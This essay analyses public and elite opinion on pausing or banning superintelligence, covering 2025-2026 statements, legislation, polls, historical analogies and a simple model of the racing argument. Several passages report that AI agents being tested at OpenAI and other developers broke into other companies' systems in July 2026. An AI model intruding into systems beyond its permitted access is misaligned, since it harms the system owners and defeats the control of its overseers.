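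Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In Time magazine that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by destroying any data centre used to break the rules. Most commentators treated this as a fringe position.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the institute released in October 2025, came much closer to that view. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The 2023 pause could have ended after six months regardless of progress, but the prohibition would end only when both conditions were met. Because public support is a separate condition, governments would have to keep even a safe superintelligence banned if people did not want it. The statement does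 not specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

Several groups of signatories were new. The Future of Life Institute listed evangelical leaders such as Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Bengio, Russell, Wozniak and Harari had also signed the 2023 letter. Hinton had not signed that letter, but he signed the new statement. Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not.

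Moore had been an early supporter and adviser of Trump, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The Future of Life Institute funds Transformer's publisher.) The White House was unmoved. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had recently dismissed the existential risk of AI, and its AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Signing a single sentence takes little commitment, and the signatories may not have agreed on what it meant. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, while Yudkowsky and Soares would be unlikely to describe their own position that way.

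Politicians began to take up the idea. Miotti reported in June 2026 that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada had warned of an extinction-level threat and called for binding limits, up to a ban. His wording could include many who would accept less than a ban, and ControlAI lobbies for a ban.

### A ban in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act brought the idea into American legislation in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Its supporters include employees of the companies building advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that people should not gamble on which. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who stressed that he was speaking only for himself, thought existential catastrophe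 was the most likely outcome of the present course.

Defining what to ban is difficult. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A strict official might decide that companies already sell such systems. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

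The pause would also cover more systems than its name suggests. *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, in The Standard, reports that the House version defines advanced AI as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. That is half of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Companies could not train or even fine-tune such systems until the rules were ready.

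The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. The next day Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona and an original sponsor of the bill, said that a pause and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda "on day 1", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Voters in several places had also voted against data centres, but Tom's Hardware cautions that electricity bills and noise explain much of that opposition, so it is poor evidence of support for a ban.

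Ansari and Sanders repeated their demands at the end of the month, after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted the statistician Will Fithian's objection that Wang had not said Meta would stop or that governments should stop it. Another critic, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, said there was no risk of superintelligence arriving and that the real danger was the people in charge, whom she called "technofascists".

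In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI should be treated as a national emergency. A new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign costing at least $1 million for a halt to all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Some Republicans have also proposed ways of slowing AI. But the Associated Press found no consensus in Congress, where the leading proposals are for safety standards, independent evaluation and compulsory incident reporting, all of which assume that companies will go on building.

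### Never, not yet, or just slower

The public was cautious before most politicians were. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 Americans, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The poll question did not include the option of nobody building AI at all. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that elite and popular opinion seemed to diverge.

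In autumn 2025, a Bryson Gillette survey for the Future of Life Institute gave 2,000 adults short definitions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, then asked whether each should be developed. For superhuman AI, 30% said nobody should ever develop it and 34% said developers should wait for confirmation that it was safe and controllable, according to Transformer. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that 17% opposed ever developing expert-level AI, a little over half the share for superhuman AI, and 40% wanted a halt until it was safe.

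Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", but Tegmark went too far in concluding that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. Another 64% chose "never" or "not until safe", which leaves about 31% who took some other position or had none. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition when it paid for the survey, and it published the results alongside the statement.

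Three polls in September 2026 came from sponsors without such a campaign, though all of them followed weeks of alarming news. Public First, a British polling firm, interviewed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September, just after Amodei had called for a slower pace. Respondents chose between pausing, because AI was already good enough, and continuing, because it could bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, and for continuing from 30.6% to 39.8%, according to IRTAFAX, a Ukrainian news site. Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reported a majority for a pause, but the figures support only "about half".

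In the United States, 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026). Trump's voters were nearly evenly split, with 44% for a pause and 40% for continuing, while voters on the left favoured a pause by 58% to 28%. Only 16% of Trump's voters and 13% of voters on the left answered "don't know", so people who voted for neither side must have given that answer much more often.

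In a Quinnipiac University poll that gave Americans four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked only about speed. It found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

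| Position | Share | Source | Sample | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never develop superhuman AI | 30% | Transformer | 2,000 US adults, Sept–Oct 2025 | Future of Life Institute |
| Develop it only once it is safe and controllable | 34% | Transformer | Same survey | Same |
| Stop powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 Sept 2026 | Quinnipiac University |
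| Slow down | 47% | Quinnipiac University Poll | Same survey | Same |
| Pause, when the alternative is to continue | 48% | Blaze Media | 2,064 US adults, 13–15 Sept 2026 | Politico |
| Slow down, when the alternative is to speed up | 72% | Vox | 1,001 Americans, 2023 | AI Policy Institute |
| AI is developing too fast | 64% | Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 Sept 2026 | Associated Press and NORC |

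Two of these surveys found the same figure, 64%, for different opinions. In 2025, 64% of respondents would have forbidden superhuman AI, either for now or permanently. In 2026, 64% thought AI was moving too fast, but many of them might be satisfied with slower development. The results also depend on the options offered. When Public First offered only a pause or continued development, 48% of Americans chose the pause. When Quinnipiac also offered a middle option in the same month, only 30% wanted to stop. Some of the difference may come from the words "powerful" and "until their safety can be evaluated", but many supporters of a pause would probably settle for slowing down.

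CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that very few of the 2,051 adults it polled with YouGov on 16–18 September wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, and most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% said slowing AI would be a good thing.

A condition such as "until it is safe" also allows someone to build advanced AI once the condition is met. The AI Policy Institute, which favours tighter regulation, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that voters preferred compulsory safety standards to every alternative it offered, and wanted companies to build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down. Such voters think nobody has yet earned permission to build these systems, but they do not rule out that someone could.

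Most Americans also don't seem to share Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason for saying nobody should build it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. People who fear misuse have good reason to ask who is building it. Opposition to creating AI of any kind is weaker still. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans rejected the view that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 35.6% agreed that it would be irresponsible not to create it.

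In 2023 Americans preferred slowing AI down to speeding it up by nine to one, and in 2026 those who thought it was moving too fast outnumbered those who thought it was moving too slowly by eight to one. The questions differ, so the results don't prove that opinion stood still, but they don't suggest a large shift either. Opinion moved more visibly among elites. Senators, retired military leaders and AI lab employees now publicly support a ban that had few defenders outside Yudkowsky's circle in 2023.

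## What changes people's minds about a builder?

Most of the events that might turn people against a builder of advanced AI took place within about three months in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and other developers then disclosed similar intrusions. By mid-September, a researcher at Anthropic had publicly resigned because he thought AI might wipe out humanity. More than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories had also signed a letter asking for slower progress, and the heads of several laboratories had agreed with them. Pollsters interviewed Americans before, during and after these events.

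### Accidents

The most useful polls are those of the news agency Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos, which have asked about AI repeatedly.

| Date of poll | Question | Result | Recent news |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Could AI threaten civilisation? | 61% of adults said yes | GPT-4; the open letter for a six-month pause |
| August 2025 | Could AI get out of control and risk humankind's future? | About 62% of voters said yes | No comparable accident |
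| August 2026 | Is AI's effect on society positive or negative? | 36% of adults said negative | The July intrusions |
| 17–20 September 2026 | Same as August 2026 | 39% of adults said negative | The resignation; the calls for a slowdown |
| 30 September–5 October 2026 | Same as August 2025 | 62% of voters said yes | The White House accord on safety |

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the 39% was the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos began asking the question in March. But the three-point rise from 36% may be due to chance. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,215 adults for a Reuters poll on 21–24 August, and 1,277 in September. If the 36% comes from that August poll, the margin of error on the change is 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,215 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277), or 3.8 points, which is more than the rise itself.

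The timing doesn't suggest that the intrusions caused the change either. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed theirs in July, so any immediate effect should already have been in the August figure. A slower effect is possible, since many people may not have heard about the intrusions until the resignation and the calls for a slowdown put AI back in the headlines.

Fear for humanity's future moved even less. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% had this fear in October 2026, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The October poll included 3,526 registered voters, enough to detect a change of four or five points. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) gives almost the same figure for a similar question.

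People seem to worry about what happened in July. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, and 73% of them, including majorities in both parties, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Fewer saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs (65%) or increasing inequality (54%). One poll can't show whether the intrusions raised the hacking figure, though, because ordinary criminals had been breaking into computers for decades.

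### Why did fear hardly move?

In August 2025, a year before the intrusions became news, 67% of Americans already expected AI to have consequences that people could not control, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Someone who already thought AI could endanger humanity would give the same answer after hearing about the break-in, even if she had become much more worried.

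The wording may also hide a change in how strongly people feel, since even someone with a slight suspicion can agree that AI "could" get out of control. In the October poll, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction. The 62% could therefore have become more afraid without the total changing, and Reuters has published nothing that would rule this out.

Differences in wording often change poll results more than the shifts over time that journalists report. In the September Reuters poll, 39% called AI's effect on society negative, 11% called it positive, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. Three weeks later, 57% told the same polling firm that AI was bad for society and 42% that it was good. The 18-point gap between the two negative shares is six times as large as the rise between August and September. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*,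 compared five national surveys for Our World in Data, a research site, and found more negative than positive views in all of them, though the shares varied widely. He left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, while the Pew Research Center found 3% when it asked a panel recruited at random.

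These explanations are less convincing because opinion on another question in the Reuters polls did change. Between August 2025 and October 2026, the share of respondents who thought the government should not use AI to choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% to 57%. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic took place during that period and may have contributed. The polls could therefore detect a change of opinion, but they showed none about humanity's future.

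The question about humanity's future is also about the technology rather than the companies building it, and confidence in the companies did fall. The share of Americans with little or no confidence in large technology companies rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2025 and 41% in summer 2026, according to Gallup figures in HeadTopics' *Desconfianza Masiva en Tech*. In a CNN poll in May 2026, 69% did not trust companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon to act in their customers' interests, up from 58% in 2019. In a Fox News poll in June, 52% of voters saw big technology companies as the greater threat and 47% big government, whereas in 2019 government had led by 58% to 35%. The CNN and Fox polls came before the July intrusions, so something else had already damaged the companies' standing.

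### Warnings and resignations

The warnings reached the public. According to The Straits Times, 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But the calls do not seem to have made the public like AI less for long. Navigator Research, a polling project aligned with the Democrats, found 42% favourable to AI and 51% unfavourable in a survey it published in mid-September. Its next survey, on 1–5 October, found 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable (*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*, 2026).

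The warnings and accidents had a much more visible effect on elites. Joel Thayer writes in Townhall, a conservative magazine, that the staff letter was a response to the July break-in, and that Dario Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace was a response to the letter. Thayer advises the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, and opposes a complete halt. Yet he calls the testing that led to the intrusions "near-wanton" and wants developers to stop racing to build AI that improves itself.

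It is less clear that these people had become more afraid. Amodei's one-in-four estimate of disaster dates from 2025, and many of the employees had presumably joined a laboratory because they took the danger seriously. But they had changed what they were willing to ask for in public. An engineer who thinks her work is dangerous may keep quiet to protect her job, or because she worries that a rival would carry on. An accident at a leading laboratory gives her something concrete to point to, and a letter with 1,300 names is safer to sign. Members of the public had few such reasons to hide their fears from pollsters, so they had fewer hidden fears to reveal.

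That would explain why elite positions changed a great deal while public fear barely changed, but it is an inference from the order of events. Nobody seems to have polled the employees before and after July. The letter's signatories are also self-selected, and their colleagues may not have changed their minds at all.

Whether the public listens to an insider may depend on whether they know who he is. In Navigator's October survey, 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Amodei, three weeks after his essay had led the news, and 65% were unfamiliar with Sam Altman. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, when asked whom they trusted to regulate AI, people favoured independent experts outside both the industry and the government.

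### Broken promises

Laboratories have gone back on several public commitments, including OpenAI's cap on investors' returns and Google's pledge not to develop weapons. The people who responded were mostly elites. State attorneys general objected to OpenAI's restructuring, Elon Musk sued over it, and some safety researchers left. These responses are good evidence that when a laboratory breaks a promise, it can lose the support of people who paid attention to that promise.

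The evidence that the public cares how a builder behaves is weak, since most Americans don't know who runs these companies, let alone what their charters once promised. In October, 13% viewed Altman favourably and 22% unfavourably, compared with 6% and 12% for Amodei. Among those with an opinion, about 37% liked Altman and 33% liked Amodei, so Anthropic's reputation for caution had evidently not made its chief executive more popular. Being unknown probably also lowered Amodei's score in CNBC's yes-or-no poll of young adults.

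Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reports that in July 2026, voters in closely contested congressional districts disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers, which is a different grievance from broken promises. A researcher could test the effect of broken promises directly by telling half of a sample that a named company had dropped a safety commitment, then asking everyone whether they would let that company build superintelligence. No published survey seems to have done this.

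### Displays of capability, and a rival's progress

The clearest change in public opinion since 2018 came after people saw what AI could do. In 2021, 37% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, and by 2023 the figure was 52%, according to IPS Journal. Pew had simplified its question in the meantime, as Roser points out, but it found only 38% in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the rise came in the following eight months, as millions of people tried the chatbot. GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause also came out in those months, so warnings about AI may explain part of the rise.

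Since then developers have released far more capable systems, but in June 2026 the figure was again 52%. ChatGPT surprised people who had never thought about AI, but later systems that wrote better code or proved harder theorems probably surprised far fewer of them. Officials seem to respond to capability more often than the public does, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5, perhaps because somebody briefs them on each new model.

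The same division appears when a rival makes progress, as it did after DeepSeek's success. In the September Reuters poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% to stay ahead of other countries. The question overstates the difference, because few people will tell a pollster they oppose responsibility. Many would probably rather not choose, since most people in the CBS News poll that month wanted both a slower pace and a lead over China.

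### Party loyalty

Concern about AI was not strongly partisan before the summer. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* reports a similar gap in the University of Pennsylvania's survey of 16 June to 19 July, in which 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to affect the country negatively over ten years. The October ABC News poll found much wider gaps, with 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans saying AI was bad for society, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction. The questions differ, though, and a poll with no middle option tends to exaggerate a party gap.

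Navigator asked Republicans for their view of AI three times, using the same question. In December 2025, 55% were favourable and 38% unfavourable. By September 2026 they were split, 47% to 48%, and in early October 54% were favourable and 39% unfavourable. In between, Trump had met the heads of the leading companies at the White House, argued that they should regulate themselves, and called the warnings about AI a "hoax".

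The recovery looks like Republicans following Trump, but most Americans (59%) had heard little or nothing about his meeting or his order renaming AI. Chance could also account for much of the change. Republicans' net rating rose by 16 points, and the margin of error on that change would be around 14 points if each survey included about 350 Republicans.

Musk's net rating in October was −20 among all Americans but +31 among Republicans, probably because of his support for Trump. Even so, 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, so liking Musk has not led most of them to trust the industry to regulate itself.

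Neither party has persuaded most voters that it can handle AI. In October 32% trusted the Democrats more and 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans more, while 44% trusted neither or were unsure. On immigration, only 20% trusted neither or were unsure. Voters who don't yet know what their party thinks about AI could change their minds quickly once its leaders agree on a position.

### Jobs and data centres

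Fear for jobs was widespread before the intrusions. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early June 2026, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026). The worry was fairly even across ages, sexes and levels of education. If people were reacting mainly to their own experience, it should have varied more, because current AI systems do office work much better than plumbing or nursing. More likely, most had read about layoffs at companies such as Intuit, the software firm, which said in May that it would cut 17% of its staff.

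Using AI does not reliably make people approve of it. In Navigator's October survey, 56% used it at least weekly, up seven points since December, and the heaviest users also wanted more regulation. In the ABC News poll, 50% said AI was good for them, but only 42% said it was good for society.

Data centres have provoked a stronger reaction. In a Quinnipiac poll published at the start of October, 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans opposed building an AI data centre in their own community, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that opposition to local construction had jumped since December. Most opponents cannot have lived beside a data centre, so they were objecting to what they expected, mainly noise and power and water use.

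Local opposition to data centres is a greater risk to politicians than to the laboratories. The Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported local data centres and 8% liked them. AI as a whole ranked eleventh of 16 issues, with 44% calling it very important to their vote. A resident who defeats a planning application might be content if the company built its data centre in another county.

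### Nuclear power in Germany

Germany closed its nuclear power stations after an accident in Japan. A tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant on 11 March 2011, and within four days Angela Merkel's government had ordered Germany's seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months. At the end of June, parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

Merkel's position changed much more than the public's. Germans had been protesting against nuclear power since the 1970s, and fallout from the Chernobyl accident had reached them in 1986. An earlier government had passed a law to phase out the reactors, and when Merkel extended their working lives in 2010, polls found that most Germans disagreed. She gave up that extension after the Fukushima accident in 2011. An approaching election in Baden-Württemberg, which her party had governed for almost 58 years, gave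 her a reason to move fast. The Greens, who had opposed nuclear power since their foundation, won control there that March. In Britain, which had no comparable movement, support for nuclear power fell after Fukushima and recovered within about a year.

Merkel said the Fukushima accident had changed her view of nuclear risk because it happened in a country as technically advanced as Japan. German engineers had not discovered a new fault in German reactors, and in May 2011 the official safety commission judged them better protected than Fukushima against floods and power cuts. But the operators and their regulators had said that such an accident was practically impossible, and Germans could now judge that claim against what had happened in Japan.

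Like Fukushima, the AI intrusions of 2026 gave elites a reason to move towards a public that was already worried. But the intrusions did not force any towns to evacuate, and the US had no equivalent of the German party that had campaigned against nuclear power for thirty years. Germans who wanted the reactors closed knew which party to vote for, whereas 44% of Americans trusted neither party on AI.

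### Genetically modified food in Europe

Europeans turned against genetically modified food without any accident involving it. In 1996 two British supermarkets began selling a tomato purée made from modified tomatoes, clearly labelled and cheaper than the ordinary kind, and it sold well. The same year, modified soya from the United States began to arrive mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which products contained it. That year the British government also admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease", after years of assuring the public that beef was safe.

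The public therefore had little trust left in the food companies and regulators who now vouched for modified soya. In 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a scientist at a British research institute, announced on television that modified potatoes had harmed his rats, and the institute suspended him. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged his experiments flawed, but by then many people had concluded that the authorities were hiding something. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products in 1998 and 1999, and European governments approved no new modified crops until 2004.

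Here the public's distrust moved from the managers of one technology to the managers of another. The same is plausible for AI, because confidence in the large technology companies was already falling before the intrusions, over issues such as privacy and social media. An opinion piece in IPS Journal similarly attributes Americans' declining faith in vaccines to a loss of trust in institutions rather than to new evidence. In any of these cases, the distrust may partly result from dislike of the product.

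People would have to give up more to avoid AI than they did to avoid modified soya. The soya offered European shoppers no obvious benefit, and they could easily avoid it once supermarkets had removed it, whereas more than half of Americans now use AI every week. Distrust also does not always lead people to act. The share of Americans who thought modified food was safe fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% in 2020, without any major accident, and most Americans went on eating it.

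## How do views about the builders make a pause easier or harder?

Someone who thinks OpenAI is careless may still want it to continue if she expects a worse company or country to take its place. This is the rival argument, which is that a careful builder should keep going because a worse one would otherwise get there first. The founders of the private laboratories used it to justify entering the race, and American officials use it about China. Its strength depends on a few opinions about the builders, which some simple algebra helps to separate.

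### The rival argument in numbers

Suppose A and B are racing to build superintelligence, and an observer thinks A is careful and B is reckless. She puts the chance of disaster at a if A builds it first, at b if B does, and at c if both stop. c is above zero because the pause may end too early or someone else may build it in secret. She gives A a probability p of winning the race. If A stops, B also stops with probability r. Otherwise B continues and builds it first.

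If A keeps racing, the chance of disaster is p × a + (1 − p) × b, which equals b − p(b − a). If A stops, the chance is r × c + (1 − r) × b, which equals b − r(b − c). Both expressions start from b, the risk if B were certain to win, and subtract whatever A's choice achieves. As long as b is larger than c, A's stopping lowers the risk only if

r > p(b − a) ÷ (b − c)

With invented figures of 10% for a, 30% for b, 5% for c and 0.7 for p, racing carries a 16% chance of disaster, and stopping is safer only if r is above 0.7 × 20 ÷ 25, or 56%. The observer must therefore think the reckless builder is more likely than not to stop if the careful one does. If she distrusts the two builders equally and puts both a and b at 20%, the threshold falls to zero, and any chance that B would stop makes stopping safer.

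Every row below uses the same invented p and c, and a and b always average 20%, so only the gap between the builders changes.

| Risk if A builds first (a) | Risk if B builds first (b) | Risk if A keeps racing | r must be above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35% | 14% | 70% |
| 10% | 30% | 16% | 56% |
| 15% | 25% | 18% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

If an observer trusts laboratory A much more than its rivals, it is hard to justify A stopping alone, because she would give up a good chance of the safer outcome. She gives up nothing if she distrusts them all equally. A laboratory that persuades people it is much safer than its rivals therefore also gives them a reason not to want it to stop.

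General fear of the technology has the opposite effect. If the observer adds 30 points to both risks, making A's 40% and B's 60%, the gap is still 20 points but r needs to be only about 25%. For someone who gives a careful laboratory a 95% chance of disaster and a careless one 99%, as in the earlier illustration of Yudkowsky and Soares's view, r needs to be only 3%.

Pollsters do not ask people for these probabilities, but how much more people trust one builder than another matters in the same way. In 2026, most American voters would not name any of eight companies as the one they trusted most, which suggests they see only small differences among them. Many officials, and many of the same voters, see a much larger difference between any American company and China. A person can therefore reject the rival argument when OpenAI uses it about Google and accept it when the president uses it about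 China.

The result also depends on what a pause would achieve. If c were 20% instead of 5%, r would have to exceed 140%, which is impossible. Supporters of a pause therefore have to explain how the extra time would make superintelligence safer. Builders who say that safety researchers need to study the newest models are implying that c is not much lower than a.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only disasters. Anyone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases would also count the harm of delay, and would want a higher r before asking A to stop. The formula also leaves out profit. If everybody distrusted A and B equally, A would lose its safety reason for racing and keep its commercial one. But winning may be worth less than builders assume. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cyberattacks, or the threat of them, could keep a leader from gaining a large advantage.

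A also makes only one decision in the formula. In practice, it could stop for three months, watch what B did and start again, so if it misjudged B, it would lose part of its lead but not necessarily the race. How long it could wait depends on the size of the lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower, and finds that a leader pausing alone can wait at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Even if the leader chooses the best moment, the chance of a global catastrophe in the model is 29%. If both sides pause and neither cheats, the chance is 6.7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36 months.

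Those figures are based on the assumption that AI development at full speed would take 18 months to get through its most dangerous stretch. If that stretch took 36 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 49% when the leader paused alone and 26.1% when both paused for 24 months. The percentages therefore depend on the assumption, but pausing together is much safer than pausing alone in both cases.

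There are usually more than two builders. If A had four rivals and each had an independent 80% chance of following it, the chance of all four stopping would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That falls short of the 56% in the first example, even though each one would probably stop. Rivals' decisions are not really independent, since each would be more willing to stop after seeing another do so.

### When the race makes everybody less careful

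The formula also treats a and b as fixed, but competition can change how much care a builder takes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competing teams choose their level of care. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, the chance of disaster is 20%.

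Each team also has a degree of enmity towards the others. At an enmity of 0, it does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When no team knows how skilled anybody is, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and μ is the range of skill, so that a high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. (If μ is larger than e × n, the teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.) With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams 80%. If enmity falls to a half, two teams produce no risk and five produce 60%.

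All the teams in this model cut corners, and they cut more when they dislike the prospect of a rival winning. None is careful or reckless by character. A builder that thinks its rival is dangerous is therefore likely to become more dangerous itself. The rival argument omits this effect when it uses the level of care A would take if nobody were chasing it. If the race raises A's risk from 10% to 20% in the first example, the r needed for A to stop falls from 56% to 28%. If B would also take more care without a competitor, so that its risk fell from 30% to 25%, an r of 10% would be enough.

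In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams cannot agree to stop. In two models from 2026, builders can pause, and both models replace the fixed r with a decision that B makes for its own reasons. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

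In that model, neither firm has to think the other is good, because each relies on the other's fear of losing everything. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two states. When both consider a loss of control bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. In other cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so. In a less hopeful case, the leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the state behind it races because it sees a chance to overtake. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, though a campaigner would have had little reason to invent the less hopeful case.

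### Licences and the builders already in place

An observer who thinks one builder is much more careful than the other can support letting only that one build, instead of a pause. In the first example, licensing only A would cut the risk from 16% to 10%, while stopping both would cut it to 5%. The licence gives more than half of the reduction from stopping both and keeps the benefits of AI. If she puts both builders at 20%, licensing only one leaves the risk at 20%, so she has to stop both to reduce it. People who trust some builders much more than others will therefore tend to prefer a restriction, while people who distrust them all will tend to prefer a pause.

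A licence can then make a later pause harder. Officials who had certified a company as fit would have to explain why it should stop, and investors would have put money into a permitted business. But licensing also leaves fewer companies to persuade. If it reduced A's four rivals to two, the chance that all of them would follow A would rise from 41% to 64% on the same assumptions, which would be high enough for A to justify stopping.

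Established builders also influence what the rules require. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewriting of its safety policy that year, observes that governments find it much easier to require practices that developers already follow than practices nobody has tried. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and say that these documents became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

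A law built on what the leading laboratories already do costs them little, while a newcomer has to hire people to comply. Such a law also won't slow the leaders much, so rules that incumbents find easy to support are usually far from a pause. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention expect it to protect established firms and their profits. There is little evidence either way so far, partly because the laws are new. Anthropic's policy says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, but a company could say this and still gain from rules that burden its competitors.

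Suspicion about motives can also prevent a pause directly. If the leading laboratory proposes one, its rivals may think it wants to keep its lead, and if a trailing laboratory does, the leader may think it wants time to catch up. In the month he incorporated xAI, Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Such a proposal may still be right, but each builder will be less likely to follow it, which lowers r in the formula.

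### Would a rival keep its promise?

B has to agree to stop and then do so. If an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that B would sign an agreement and a 60% chance that it would then comply, r is 48%, which is too low in the first example. If inspections raised the chance of compliance to 90%, r would be 72%, which is high enough, even if her opinion of B's character did not improve.

Without inspections, the opinion that B is reckless weakens the case for a pause in two ways. Somebody who holds it will put b high, and will probably also expect B to cheat, which makes r low. The two judgements are separate, since a careless laboratory might keep a promise that it could not break unnoticed, and a careful one might break a promise because it trusted its own precautions. An official who treats them as one will overestimate the case against stopping.

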